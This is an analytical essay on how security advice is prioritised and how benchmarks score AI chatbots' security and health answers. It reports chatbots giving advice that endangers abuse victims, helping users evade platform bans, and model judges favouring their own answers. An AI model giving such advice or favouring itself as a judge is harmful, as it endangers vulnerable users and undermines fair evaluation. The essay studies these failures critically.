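The compliance budget is a plausible description of how people behave, but there is little evidence for a threshold. Seventeen interviews can show that people feel overburdened, but not the point at which one more demand makes them drop others. A direct test would give similar people different numbers of security tasks and count how many they keep doing. Sasse's slides describe laboratory studies of perceived effort, using a modified version of a standard workload questionnaire, as still under way.

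The 118 interviews fit the budget idea, but they also show that it doesn't explain everything. Kirlappos and colleagues found that employees break security rules because they don't know about them, because following them takes too much effort, or because following them is impossible. Only the second reason fits the budget idea well. Sasse also co-wrote both interview studies, so they aren't independent tests.

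The evidence from the bank experiment is mixed. Workers who had taken longer to log in during the first round were slightly less likely to choose two-factor authentication in the second, which suggests that people respond to effort. But workers who picked stronger passwords were no less likely to turn it on, so there was no sign that taking one precaution made people less willing to take another. This isn't strong evidence against a budget, because the workers spent only about two and a half minutes logging in per round, which is unlikely to have exhausted their patience.

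Most of this research also concerns employees, who face rules and possible penalties. *Confident yet Concerned* (2026), a study of computing students' attitudes to security, still describes the budget as a workplace theory and notes that students aren't under the same demands. Applying it to people at home is a reasonable analogy, since their time is also limited, but their willingness to follow advice may fall gradually rather than at a clear threshold.

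### Why the lists keep growing

Advice overload occurs when there is more advice than a person can follow, so which parts they act on depends on chance or convenience. It was already easy to find in 2009, when Herley counted 51 security tips on the website of the US government's computer emergency team, each leading to at least a page of text.

Neil, Sri Ramulu and colleagues asked 21 people who write security advice how they decide what to include (*Who Comes Up with this Stuff?*, 2023). Twelve were freelancers, six worked for universities and three in industry. Their answers help explain why the lists are so long.

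One reason is that writers add advice in response to events. Sixteen of the 21 said they updated their advice after new incidents or trends, such as a new email scam or a ransomware attack on another university. Few described any process for removing advice. When asked which topics they gave less priority, most had little to say, although four mentioned dropping advice about obsolete technology. One university writer admitted that checking whether old pages were still relevant was something "we're not really that good at".

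Twenty of the writers consulted outside material, such as technical standards, privacy laws and government websites. They named 20 sources in total, but only five of these came up in six or more interviews. Their priorities also varied. Ten writers put online fraud high on the list and five mentioned passwords and authentication, while each of the 12 other topics came from four writers or fewer. Some of this variety makes sense, because a university and a defence company face different problems, but a member of the public who searches the web finds advice written for all of these audiences.

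Neil and colleagues had suspected that organisations list everything to protect themselves from lawsuits. Of the 21 writers, seven said lawyers were regularly involved, seven said lawyers were sometimes involved, and seven either said lawyers weren't involved or didn't know. The researchers concluded that legal review doesn't explain the range of advice, which seems right given how many writers work without it. The sample is small, though, and the freelancers mostly wrote for companies' employees rather than the public.

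Herley explains why advice accumulates by comparing users' attention to a common pasture, which villagers overgraze because each gains from adding another animal while all share the damage. Similarly, an organisation that adds a tip gets whatever benefit it brings, while the burden falls on users and on everyone else who wants their attention. Someone who removes a tip, however, gains nothing and may get the blame if something goes wrong.

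In *More is Not the Answer*, Herley adds that the security industry often asks users for effort when it could solve the problem itself. Thieves who steal a website's file of scrambled passwords can test guesses against it very quickly, so websites tell people to choose passwords that would survive this. The websites could instead protect the file better, which would spare every user the trouble. Even small efforts add up across many users. If two billion people each spend five seconds a day typing passwords, together they spend about 1,389 working years every day.

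He proposes making advice "effort-neutral", so that anyone who asks users to do more must also say what they can stop doing. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), a post on Bentham's Gaze by a security researcher at University College London, argues that organisations usually present a recommended action as the only option, without comparing it with what people already do. They also leave users to work out which older advice no longer applies, even though they assume these users know little about security. The post suggests that even "keep your software up-to-date" should specify which devices it applies to, when to check and what the update will change.

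### Choosing within the budget

Prioritising advice under a limited budget is a problem with an exact mathematical form. Suppose each piece of advice i has a cost cᵢ and a benefit bᵢ, and a person is willing to spend at most B. The best choice is the set S that

maximises Σ bᵢ, subject to Σ cᵢ ≤ B,

where both sums run over the items in S. Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, because it resembles packing the most useful things into a bag with a weight limit.

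In the invented example below, the person will spend up to 60 minutes a month on security, and two experts have estimated, in points, how much each of five pieces of advice would help.

| Piece of advice | Minutes a month | Benefit, expert A | Benefit, expert B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use a password manager | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| Use two-factor login | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| Turn on automatic updates | 10 | 20 | 30 |
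| Run antivirus checks | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Inspect every link | 30 | 10 | 30 |

Both experts think all five measures help, but doing all of them would take 110 minutes. By A's estimates, the best set that fits in an hour is the password manager, two-factor login and updates, which takes 60 minutes and scores 90 points. By B's estimates, it is two-factor login, updates and inspecting links, which also takes 60 minutes and scores 95. Both sets include two-factor login and updates, which together take 30 minutes, so the experts disagree only about how to use the other 30.

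Now suppose an adviser hands over all five items in no particular order, and the person spends the hour on inspecting links, antivirus checks and updates. By A's estimates, this earns 10 + 5 + 20 = 35 points, when the same hour could have earned 90. Researchers call this 55-point gap regret. Every item was good advice by both experts' estimates, and the person followed as much of it as they could.

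Both experts recommend two-factor login and updates to someone who will spend only 30 minutes, and everything to someone who will spend 110 minutes. Their disagreement affects the advice only for some amounts of time in between. An adviser who knows that someone has very little time may therefore be able to give an answer both experts would accept.

Choosing items by benefit per minute is a good rule of thumb, but it doesn't always give the best set. By B's estimates, updates are worth 3 points a minute, two-factor login 1.75 and antivirus checks 1.25. Doing all three gives 90 points in 50 minutes and leaves ten minutes, which isn't enough for either of the remaining items. Replacing antivirus checks with inspecting links fills the hour and raises the total to 95.

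Adding up the benefits is a simplification, because the value of one precaution often depends on the others. A password manager and two-factor login both protect against thieves who try stolen passwords on other sites, so having both may be worth less than the sum of their points. If A thought this overlap reduced the total by 30 points, A's favourite set would fall from 90 points to 60, and A would do better to replace two-factor login with antivirus checks, which would bring the total to 65. Precautions can also reinforce each other. For example, a strong password is more useful when updates keep out keyloggers.

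Estimates of the effort that advice requires are simplified too. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) sets out a formal way to identify the burdens and benefits of each piece of advice, but a figure in minutes leaves out the interruptions and annoyance that Sasse describes. It also doesn't show when the effort comes. A password manager might take two hours to set up and then save a little time at every login, so someone who gives up after the first hour gains very little.

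## How AI security advice is scored now

Two studies from June 2026 score AI answers to everyday security questions. Both assign a value to each part of an answer, much as the two invented experts did for each precaution. In HelpBench, Meiklejohn and colleagues fix the points in advance. Kim and colleagues list what a good answer should cover and use language models to rate each item's importance. Leading models do well on both tests, but their scores depend on judgments about priorities that other experts could reasonably have made differently.

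### Earlier tests

Early researchers avoided disagreements about priorities by asking questions with a single right answer. *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* (Chen, Arunasalam and Celik, 2023) tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard on 122 common misconceptions, such as the belief that any website with an encrypted HTTPS connection is trustworthy. The researchers told the chatbots they had heard each claim and asked whether it was true. Only a clear rejection counted as correct. The chatbots supported the misconception 21.3% of the time on average, and 32.6% when the researchers repeated or reworded the questions. When questions were reworded, the chatbots took at least two different positions on about 45% of the misconceptions.

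Those chatbots date from March 2023, so the error rates are out of date. The method still has an advantage, because experts who rank advice differently usually agree that a false claim is false. But most requests for advice have more than one good answer.

For *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (2025), by Prakash, Lee and colleagues, experts evaluated answers to 900 open questions that ordinary users might ask. The problems they found included outdated guidance, inaccurate steps and too many recommendations of security products, according to *AI advice in the real world*, NYU's summary of the team's research. Reading hundreds of answers gives a detailed picture, but somebody has to do it again for every new model.

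### How HelpBench turns an answer into a number

Meiklejohn and colleagues built a test that a program can rerun. They started with three million Reddit posts about privacy, safety and security and sampled 100 on each of nine topics, including account recovery, scams and harassment. Two researchers picked 50 questions per topic, dropping posts whose writers only vented, asked for emotional support or wanted to hear other people's experiences. A language model then reworded each question to sound like a message to a chatbot, and the researchers corrected the result by hand. All 450 questions are in English, shorter than 1,000 characters and answerable in one reply.

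Six researchers wrote the rubrics. For each rubric, one of them wrote a draft using their own knowledge, official product documentation and sometimes an initial version from Google's Gemini model. The drafter could also look at two sample answers from other models. A second expert then checked the draft, often changing it extensively, and the team compared rubrics for similar questions so that the same advice earned points in each.

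Each criterion is worth 5, 3, 2 or 1 points. As in the Tor example, the score is

(points for required content + points for errors avoided) / all available points.

The researchers also added criteria to every rubric for how the advice is delivered. In the example they print in full, these are worth 13 of 43 points. An answer earns 3 points for putting the most important information first, 2 for not giving more information than the question needs, and 3 for not giving too many things to do. The other 5 are for avoiding unprofessional language, commands, and exaggerated claims about how well something works.

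A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, applies the rubric as the auto-rater. It marks each criterion as met or unmet, with a short explanation, and a simple program adds up the points. To check the auto-rater, the researchers had experts score one answer to each question and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation was 0.85 overall, 0.96 for the factual criteria and 0.78 for delivery.

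These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers kept adjusting the auto-rater's instructions until the correlation stopped improving. Correlation also doesn't measure consistent leniency, so an auto-rater that gave every answer ten points more than the experts did could still have a correlation of 1. A bigger limitation is that the experts were applying their own rubrics. The 0.96 correlation shows that Gemini is good at recognising the facts they listed, but other experts might have listed different facts or given the same facts different points.

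### What a score of 82% means

Meiklejohn and colleagues asked 18 models each question five times, which gave them 40,500 answers. The average score was 82%. GPT 5.0 did best with 87%. Across all models, questions about scams were the easiest (88%) and those about tools for blocking and reporting content were the hardest (77%).

These scores make the answers look closer to perfect than they are, because even a useless answer earns points for the errors it doesn't contain. On the Tor bridges question, an answer with no relevant content would still avoid both listed errors and get 8 of the 21 factual points, or 38%.

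In the 43-point example, a user describes an elaborate way of destroying sensitive files by moving them into an encrypted vault and then shredding the vault. The method is flawed because moving a file into the vault can leave a recoverable copy outside it. The sample answer misses this and calls the method "thorough". It scores 24 of 43 points (55.8%), while a blank answer would score 18 (42%).

The sample answer also earns all 13 delivery points, including the 3 for putting the most important information first, even though it opens with the mistake. Under the auto-rater's rules, an answer can earn those 3 points by opening with either the key facts or one of the worst errors in the rubric. This makes some sense if the criterion is about getting to the point, since the answer loses 5 points elsewhere for the error. But a high delivery score then doesn't show that a model has its priorities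 right.

An alternative scoring method would subtract points for errors. The sample answer earns 11 of the 25 points for required content and makes one 5-point error, so it would get (11 − 5) / 25, or 24%. The researchers chose their method so that every score would fall between 0 and 100%. Both methods rank the answers to any one question in the same order, but subtracting points for errors would lower the 82% average.

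Poor answers are also more common than the study's headline suggests. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that one in ten answers scored below 65%, but their exact figure is 14%, or about one in seven. That share ranged from 7% for GPT 5.0 to 36% for Qwen 3, an older model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Without Qwen 3, it would still be about 13%.

On 7% of the questions, each of the 18 models averaged below 65%. The models may all lack the same knowledge, or the rubrics for these questions may contain judgments that many other experts wouldn't share. Asking a few outside experts to answer those 30 or so questions would help to tell which.

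Newer versions weren't reliably better. Grok 4.20 scored 3 percentage points lower than Grok 4, while Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 16 points higher than Qwen 3. Google's *Help-seeking and help-giving*, the public repository for HelpBench, has no table of results, but it contains the questions, rubrics and scoring code, so anyone can test a later model. Companies may also train later models on the published rubrics, even by accident, which would raise scores without improving advice. Kim and colleagues tested the most recent models in either of the June studies, GPT 5.5 and Claude 4.7.

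### How the weights pick the winner

The Tor question shows how a small change in points can change which of two answers scores higher. Suppose both answers explain that a full list of bridges is hard to compile, and both avoid the two errors. One adds that extra software disguises the traffic (5 points), and the other adds that governments can find and block bridges (3 points). The table shows their factual scores with the published points and with the 5 and 3 swapped.

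| What the answer adds | Published points | Points swapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra software disguises the traffic | 18 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| Governments can find and block bridges | 16 of 21 | 18 of 21 |

Both additions are true and useful. The user asked why a bridge hides their use of Tor, and disguised traffic is part of the explanation, which is a good reason to give it 5 points. But the user also suspected, correctly, that governments could get hold of bridges, and someone who would be in danger if caught using Tor may need to hear that more than anything else. An expert with that person in mind could easily swap the points, so even a mostly factual rubric leaves some room for disagreement about priorities.

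HelpBench has no second set of rubrics written independently, so it doesn't show how often experts would choose different points. Where the drafter began with Gemini's version, a language model first suggested the points.

The weights can also affect which model ranks first. Grok 4 included 89% of the required facts and GPT 5.0 included 85%, but GPT 5.0 scored 87% overall and Grok 4 only 83%. Most of the difference comes from the delivery penalties, such as those for giving too much information or too many things to do. GPT 5.0 incurred 14% of these penalties and Grok 4 34%. On facts alone, Grok 4 would probably have ranked slightly ahead.

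Whether GPT 5.0 deserves first place therefore depends on how much brevity is worth compared with an extra fact. Earlier evidence on limited effort suggests that brevity has some value, but nobody has established that it is worth exactly 5 points in a rubric like this one. The auto-rater's scores also match experts' scores less closely on delivery than on facts. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest testing with users to learn how much each criterion should count.

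### What goes wrong in poor answers

Some of the poor answers were wrong or incomplete, and others gave advice out of proportion to the problem. One model told a user who suspected a malware infection that the safest course was to get rid of the device. Another told someone who wanted more privacy in their payment apps to open an account at a different bank. Either step might work, but it could use up all the effort a person is willing to make before they try anything simpler.

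Models also made calm users' situations sound worse than they were. When asked a neutral question about a hypothetical case of harassment, most used words such as "stressful", "exhausting" or "absolutely horrifying and traumatic". Others speculated about people's motives, such as why someone had blocked the user on social media.

Meiklejohn and colleagues also object to advice that sets users against online platforms. Some models helped people get around account bans. Others suggested that a locked-out user email a named vice president or shame the company on social media. The researchers call such tactics unsustainable at scale, which is fair, since executives can't answer every locked-out user. But for someone trying to recover one account, the tactic may be the best option. Seven of the eight researchers work at Google, which runs several large platforms. That doesn't make them wrong,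 and helping people evade bans can hurt others, but an expert at a consumer organisation might weigh the user's interests against the platform's differently.

### Advice that endangers abuse victims

The researchers consider the failures in domestic abuse cases the most critical. When a user asked how to remove spyware, most models gave technical instructions without warning that suddenly removing it could provoke the abuser to violence. One model advised a user who was hiding from an abuser to wear a disguise to a shop, on the grounds that "abusers rarely go to stores midday."

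Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for abuse victims, Ruth and Aimee, on questions that victims had asked or plausibly might ask. Two researchers rated 268 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, comparing each with about three trusted sources. They judged that 86% of the answers fell short on at least one of these criteria. The share they considered unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee.

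The 86% reflects a strict standard, since an answer fell short if it missed a single fact. The models are also older, and the researchers didn't use any that reason at length before answering. The safety figures are still alarming, especially because the general models had instructions to put the victim's safety first. Models failed 80 times to warn that changes might lead to escalation, which was one of the most frequent problems. A VPN hides a user's internet address but doesn't stop spyware, account hijacking or harassment, yet models recommended one against these threats 21 times.

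Later models may do better, but scoring also contributes to the gap between these results and HelpBench's average of 82% on harassment questions. Those questions cover trolling and impersonation as well as abusive partners, and an answer can make up for a dangerous omission with other good content. An answer that missed only one 5-point warning in a 43-point rubric would still score 88%. Prakash and colleagues gave each answer a separate verdict of safe or unsafe, so the same omission could make an answer fail. The separate verdict seems the better guide for someone living with an abuser.

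Search engines and forums can also give unsafe advice. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) turned posts from a Reddit forum on stalking into 2,797 questions and collected guidance from Google, Reddit and five chatbots. In the sample they checked by hand, 19.6% of chatbot answers contained damaging guidance, compared with 17.3% of web pages and 13.3% of Reddit threads. Reddit's figure may be lower partly because its replies were less often relevant or specific enough to act on. Every chatbot gave some guidance that ignored the risk of escalation.

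### Scoring without fixed points

Kim and colleagues selected 270 requests for advice, 30 in each of nine categories, from their 14,727 security and privacy messages and put each request to five models ten times.

Two language models, GPT 5.5-pro and Claude 4.7, each drafted a checklist for every question, and two researchers combined the drafts. Three models then marked each item yes or no and scored the whole answer from 1 to 10. The items carry no points, and the scoring models were told not to limit themselves to the checklist. How much each item counted was therefore left to the scoring models, and may have varied from one answer to the next. HelpBench assigns points that anyone can look up, though they are open to dispute.

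The table shows the average score that each scorer gave each model.

| Answers from | Scored by Claude 4.7 | Scored by Gemini 3.1 | Scored by GPT 5.5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.5 | 8.27 | 9.04 | 8.71 | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 8.20 | 9.11 | 8.24 | 8.52 |
| Claude 4.7 | 8.24 | 8.84 | 8.32 | 8.47 |
| Qwen 3 | 7.49 | 8.37 | 7.85 | 7.90 |
| Llama 4 | 6.34 | 6.84 | 6.94 | 6.71 |

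On 98% of the questions, GPT 5.5 averaged at least 7, which the scale describes as good enough but improvable. Llama 4, an open-weight model from Meta, did so on 47%. Factual errors were the most common reason for very low scores. For example, Llama 4 mistook "dox" (to publish someone's private details) for the antibiotic doxycycline.

GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each scored their own answers highest. Kim and colleagues averaged the three scorers' marks to reduce this bias, but each of the three commercial models still supplied a third of its own score. Comparing two of these models using only the third model's scores is fairer. Claude 4.7 scored GPT 5.5 above Gemini 3.1, and Gemini 3.1 scored GPT 5.5 above Claude 4.7, so GPT 5.5 stays in first place. But GPT 5.5 scored Claude 4.7 slightly above Gemini 3.1, which reverses second and third place.

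These gaps are too small to matter much to anyone choosing a chatbot. The gap between the commercial models and Llama 4 is much larger, and all three scorers agree on it. The checklists may also have favoured the commercial models slightly, since GPT and Claude models drafted them and probably listed the sort of content they would include in their own answers.

### The same question ten times

To measure run-to-run consistency, Kim and colleagues had the scorers pick out the sentences in each answer that satisfied the checklist. Ten answers to a question form 45 pairs. For each pair, another language model estimated how far the sentences from one answer implied those from the other, in both directions. The researchers counted a question as consistently answered if these estimates averaged above 0.5 across the 45 pairs.

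Llama 4 was the most consistent model, with consistent answers to 263 of the 270 questions (97.4%), despite having the lowest quality. GPT 5.5, whose answers were good, was only one question behind. Gemini 3.1 was consistent on 94.4%, Claude 4.7 on 92.2% and Qwen 3 on 89.6%. A model can evidently give much the same mediocre answer ten times, so consistency is a poor guide to quality. The measurement may also have favoured Llama 4, because an answer that satisfies fewer checklist items supplies fewer sentences that could conflict.

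Some of the inconsistencies would hardly affect what people do. Asked whether HTTPS makes a site safe, Claude 4.7 said in one answer that it guarantees an encrypted connection and confirms the site's domain name, and in another that it guarantees only the encryption. The researchers correctly count this as a contradiction, but Claude told the user in both answers not to trust a site just because it has HTTPS. In another case, Gemini 3.1 recommended stricter file permissions for private data in one answer but not in the other, and the omission could leave a user's files less well protected.

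The measure would probably miss a change of priorities. Suppose a model's answers to two people both recommend a password manager and backups, but one answer puts the password manager first and the other puts backups first. The sentences would match, so the answers would count as consistent.

### Coverage against brevity

The same content can help an answer on one of these tests and lose it points on the other. Kim and colleagues print nine of their checklists, with 81 items in all. Most items test whether the answer covers a particular point. A few require the answer to be concise or free of irrelevant material, and only one mentions a prioritised list.

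One user, for instance, wanted the best privacy settings for WhatsApp, "like turning off blue tick", the mark that shows someone has read a message. To satisfy the whole checklist, an answer has to explain that setting, cover several others that control who can see the user's details, deal with unwanted contact, and add protections such as two-step verification or disappearing messages. One item requires clear and concise instructions and another rules out filler, but no item requires the answer to say which setting to change first.

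HelpBench's factual criteria also favour coverage, because each required fact adds points. But when scoring delivery, the auto-rater is instructed to penalise "laundry lists" of options, even when every option is relevant, and plans that are too long for the problem. The instructions give the example of a chatbot that tells a harassed person to collect detailed evidence, block the accounts, report them to several platforms, call the police, find a lawyer and contact support organisations. Each step could help, but the person may not be able to manage them all.

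Facts still account for 30 of the rubric's 43 points, compared with 5 for brevity and 3 for order. To score order, experts mark the facts that should come first, and the auto-rater checks whether they appear in the first paragraph, or the first two if the first is very short. The order of recommendations after that doesn't affect the score.

People who need the advice may want a different balance from the experts who score it. Prakash and colleagues asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse how easy the chatbots' answers would be to act on. Some called the answers "overwhelmingly long", although the experts had marked down most of Aimee's answers for leaving things out. Both complaints can be fair, since an answer can be full of generic tips and still lack the one warning that matters. Adding every fact the experts found missing would make the answers even longer, so the model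 would also have to cut something, and neither group's ratings show what the other would be willing to lose.

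## What disagreement does to a score

When experts disagree, no answer can match all of them, so their disagreement limits how high any AI adviser can score. The limit depends on whether experts disagree a little about every question or a lot about some of them, which a single agreement figure doesn't show.

### How high a score can go

Suppose experts judge a large set of AI answers as acceptable or not, and any two experts agree on 80% of them. A system judges the same answers, and its score is how often it matches a randomly chosen expert. It scores highest by giving the majority's verdict on each one.

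If every item is equally uncertain, the same share of experts, p, gives the majority verdict on each one. Two experts agree when both side with the majority or both side with the minority, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.80, which gives p ≈ 0.89.

Each expert gives the majority verdict about 89% of the time, and that is the most any system can expect to score.

Now suppose the experts are unanimous on 60% of the items and evenly split on the other 40%. Two experts always agree on the first group and agree half the time on the second, so their agreement is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80, the same as before. But a system can match only half the experts on the split items, whatever it answers, so its ceiling is also 80%.

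For yes-or-no judgments, these two cases are the extremes. Any other pattern with 80% agreement has a ceiling somewhere between 80% and 89%.

| | Every item equally uncertain | 60% unanimous, 40% evenly split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between two experts | 80% | 80% |
| Best expected match with one expert | 89% | 80% |
| Best expected match with the majority of five experts | 99% | 80% |
| Items on which four experts split two against two | 6% | 15% |

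Asking more experts helps a lot in the first case, because the majority usually outvotes the occasional dissenter. It doesn't help in the second, because the majority on a split item depends on who happened to be on the panel.

Telling the two cases apart requires at least four experts per item, because in both cases two experts would agree on 80% of items and three would be unanimous on 70%.

Many tests have fewer raters than that. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examines a collection of texts labelled by emotion, with about 3.4 raters per text. The lowest possible error on a text is 1 minus the share of people who would choose the most common label, and the average across texts is the floor for the whole test. With seven categories of emotion, estimates of that floor ran from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method.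 A representative program had an error rate of 39%, so it could have avoided a third of its errors by the lowest estimate and none by the highest.

A system can match experts more often than they match each other, although researchers often assume that the agreement rate is the ceiling. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two people who labelled items with some randomness, then trained a simple model on their labels. The model matched the people better than they matched each other (0.67 against 0.58 on F1, a score that combines false alarms and misses) because it always gave the more likely label. In the first case above, a system could likewise match experts 89% of the time while they match each other 80% of the time. It would look better than the experts even though it only predicted the answer most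 of them would give.

All of this concerns how well advice matches the views of experts, who may be wrong. If there is a correct answer, the experts' level of agreement also limits how often they can be right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves such a limit, assuming that one expert is more likely to be right when another is. In a large panel whose members agree with each other 80% of the time, the average expert can be right at most √0.80, or about 89%, of the time. However, high agreement does not guarantee that experts are right. The three experts who condemned the advice to leave passwords unchanged agreed completely, but the evidence was against them.

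### X-rays that split the radiologists

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that disagreement can make a weak system look like an expert. They treat each expert answer as a biased coin toss. If 90% of experts give the majority answer to each of 100 questions, another expert has a 99% chance of scoring at least 80. If only 60% do, that chance is about 1 in 60,000. If experts are evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, an expert does no better than someone who answers at random.

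In one test, five radiologists marked each of 500 chest X-rays for a list of findings, and the majority's verdict was the ground truth. Three other radiologists matched that verdict 95% of the time on average where all five had agreed, but only 63% where the five had split three to two.

The models' weaknesses were visible mainly on X-rays where the panel was unanimous. One task was to judge whether the image showed a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. On the 345 unanimous X-rays, the three radiologists scored 98% and Google's Gemini 3 scored 72%. On the 50 that split the panel three to two, the radiologists scored 67% and Gemini 3 scored 62%. Judged only on the split X-rays, the model would look nearly as good as the radiologists.

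The study's example of enlarged hearts is weaker. The radiologists' lead over Gemini 3 on F1 grew from 0.02 across all X-rays to 0.35 on the 162 unanimous ones. But the panel found an enlarged heart in only about six of those 162, so a couple of mistakes could change the result a lot.

A score of 63% is still better than guessing. The results suggest that expertise still counts for something on contested items, though much less than on others.

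Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared models with each other. Gemini 2.5 scored higher than the newer Gemini 3 on the X-rays that split the panel, but lower on the unanimous ones. They also reanalysed a much larger language test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Where all five human labellers had agreed, a Claude Sonnet model scored 89% and a Mistral model 69%. Where only three of the five had agreed, the scores were 61% and 50%, so Claude's lead shrank from 20 points to 11.

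This is a good reason to look at unanimous items separately, but a test of security advice that kept only those items would lose most of the questions about what to do first.

### Physicians who disagree about the same answer

Whether a chatbot's answer is good enough is more a matter of judgment than whether the patient in an X-ray has an enlarged heart. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. For each one, a physician decided whether an answer met a particular criterion in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice. Nearly every case had two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

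By the same arithmetic as before, the highest possible rate of agreement with a randomly chosen physician is between about 78% and 87%. That range can't be narrowed with only two physicians per case. The physicians judged criteria to be met 77% of the time, so a program that always answered "met" would score 77%.

Borgohain and Mariathas then found that differences between physicians explain 2.4% of the variation in these judgments and differences between criteria explain 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Little of the disagreement therefore comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

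Some of the 81.8% comes from differences between answers, because some meet a criterion and others don't, so the figure overstates the amount of unexplained disagreement. When two people disagree on 22.5% of yes-or-no cases, their disagreement contributes a variance of about 0.225 / 2 = 0.11. The total variance here is 0.18, so disagreement about the same case still accounts for roughly 62% of the variation.

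Missing information accounts for some of the disagreement. Physicians had separately labelled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Disagreement was 28.0% when a question was ambiguous or left out relevant context, 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Uncertainty in medicine may add little disagreement because physicians can agree that a question has no settled answer and also agree on whether the chatbot admitted it. But when a question leaves out something about the patient, each physician may picture a different patient, much as security experts picture different users when they recommend a hardware key.

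But these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent, but no physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Three psychiatrists after 90 minutes of calibration

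An obvious remedy is to train the experts together before they rate anything. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) did this with three psychiatrists for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. In a 90-minute session, the psychiatrists went through the rating scales, practised on sample answers and discussed their differences. Each then rated the same 360 chatbot answers to messages about mental health, scoring every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

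The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and by a common convention anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging their ratings raised the correlation to between 0.223 and 0.556. They also disagreed somewhat more about answers that risked encouraging suicide than about answers on attention deficit disorder.

The lowest figure was for how clearly an answer set out the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Another gave 170 answers a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2. Both had understood the instructions. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the other was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

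In the interviews, the three psychiatrists showed similar differences in how they approached the whole task. One first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. The third looked for attention to the person's culture and circumstances. These differences closely resemble disagreement about priorities, since all three psychiatrists would presumably want an answer to be safe, engaging and suited to the person.

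The correlations probably make the psychiatrists' disagreement look larger than it was. Like kappa, the intraclass correlation falls when raters give most items similar scores, and the psychiatrists' overall averages were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. A psychiatrist who gives nearly every answer a 2 also has little influence on which model ranks first. The study is inconsistent about whether a high score on its two harm scales means more harm or less, so it is hard to say how strict the third psychiatrist was overall. Jafari and colleagues present their result as proof that such disagreement can happen, and three psychiatrists are enough to show that.

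Narrower questions would remove part of the dispute. All three psychiatrists could surely agree on whether an answer reminds the user that they are talking to an AI, but they would still disagree about how many points the reminder deserves. Narrow questions may be one reason it mattered so little which physician judged an answer in HealthBench, where each judgment was about one specific criterion.

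### When adjudication helps

Adjudication gives every item a single label, which makes a perfect score possible in theory, but that score would mean complete agreement with the adjudicator. Elangovan and colleagues recommend treating the adjudicator's label as one more expert opinion, because a different adjudicator might have chosen another.

The case for adjudication is strongest when raters disagree because some of them missed something. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) examines how doctors grade diabetic eye disease, whose signs include tiny bulges in blood vessels. It notes that specialists usually regard discussion until everyone agrees as the best source of ground truth. A doctor who missed a bulge will normally accept it once a colleague points it out.

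Chatbot answers also contain errors that are easy to miss. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had people check answers to medical questions section by section. The first readers all agreed on 1,339 sections, and they found an error in only six of those. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for more possible errors and sent 834 doubtful sections to medical experts and fact-checkers. A first reader had passed a section that the later reviewer judged to be wrong in 70% of the comparisons with medical experts and 64% of those with fact-checkers.

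Only 2% of GPT-5's error alarms were correct according to the first readers' agreed labels, compared with 90% after adjudication. The increase is somewhat inflated because GPT-5 had helped choose which sections went to the adjudicators, who also read its comments and may have been swayed by them. Even so, the first readers had clearly missed many errors.

Adjudicators sometimes disagree with each other too. Two medical experts reviewing the same section disagreed 19% of the time, and pairs of fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time.

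The case against adjudication is that it can manufacture a consensus. Jafari and colleagues argue that it would have forced one of their psychiatrists to give up a defensible view of good care, and they worry that longer discussion would measure how far experts conform to the group. *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), which labels 1,000 Arabic social media posts related to anxiety, shows how much power adjudicators can have. Two people disagreed on 489 posts, and reviewers gave 80 of those a label that neither person had chosen. The reviewers also changed 120 of the 511 labels on which the two had agreed. It is hard to tell whether they were correcting mistakes or substituting their own reading, because nobody recorded the reasons for the 489 decisions.

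Which side is right depends on what the experts disagree about. If they disagree about whether an action works, as with public Wi-Fi, adjudication is appropriate, provided that someone brings evidence. But researchers usually adjudicate only where raters differ, so a mistake that all the raters share goes unnoticed. One way to catch such mistakes is to have a model flag possible errors in unanimous items, as Cecil and Freedman did.

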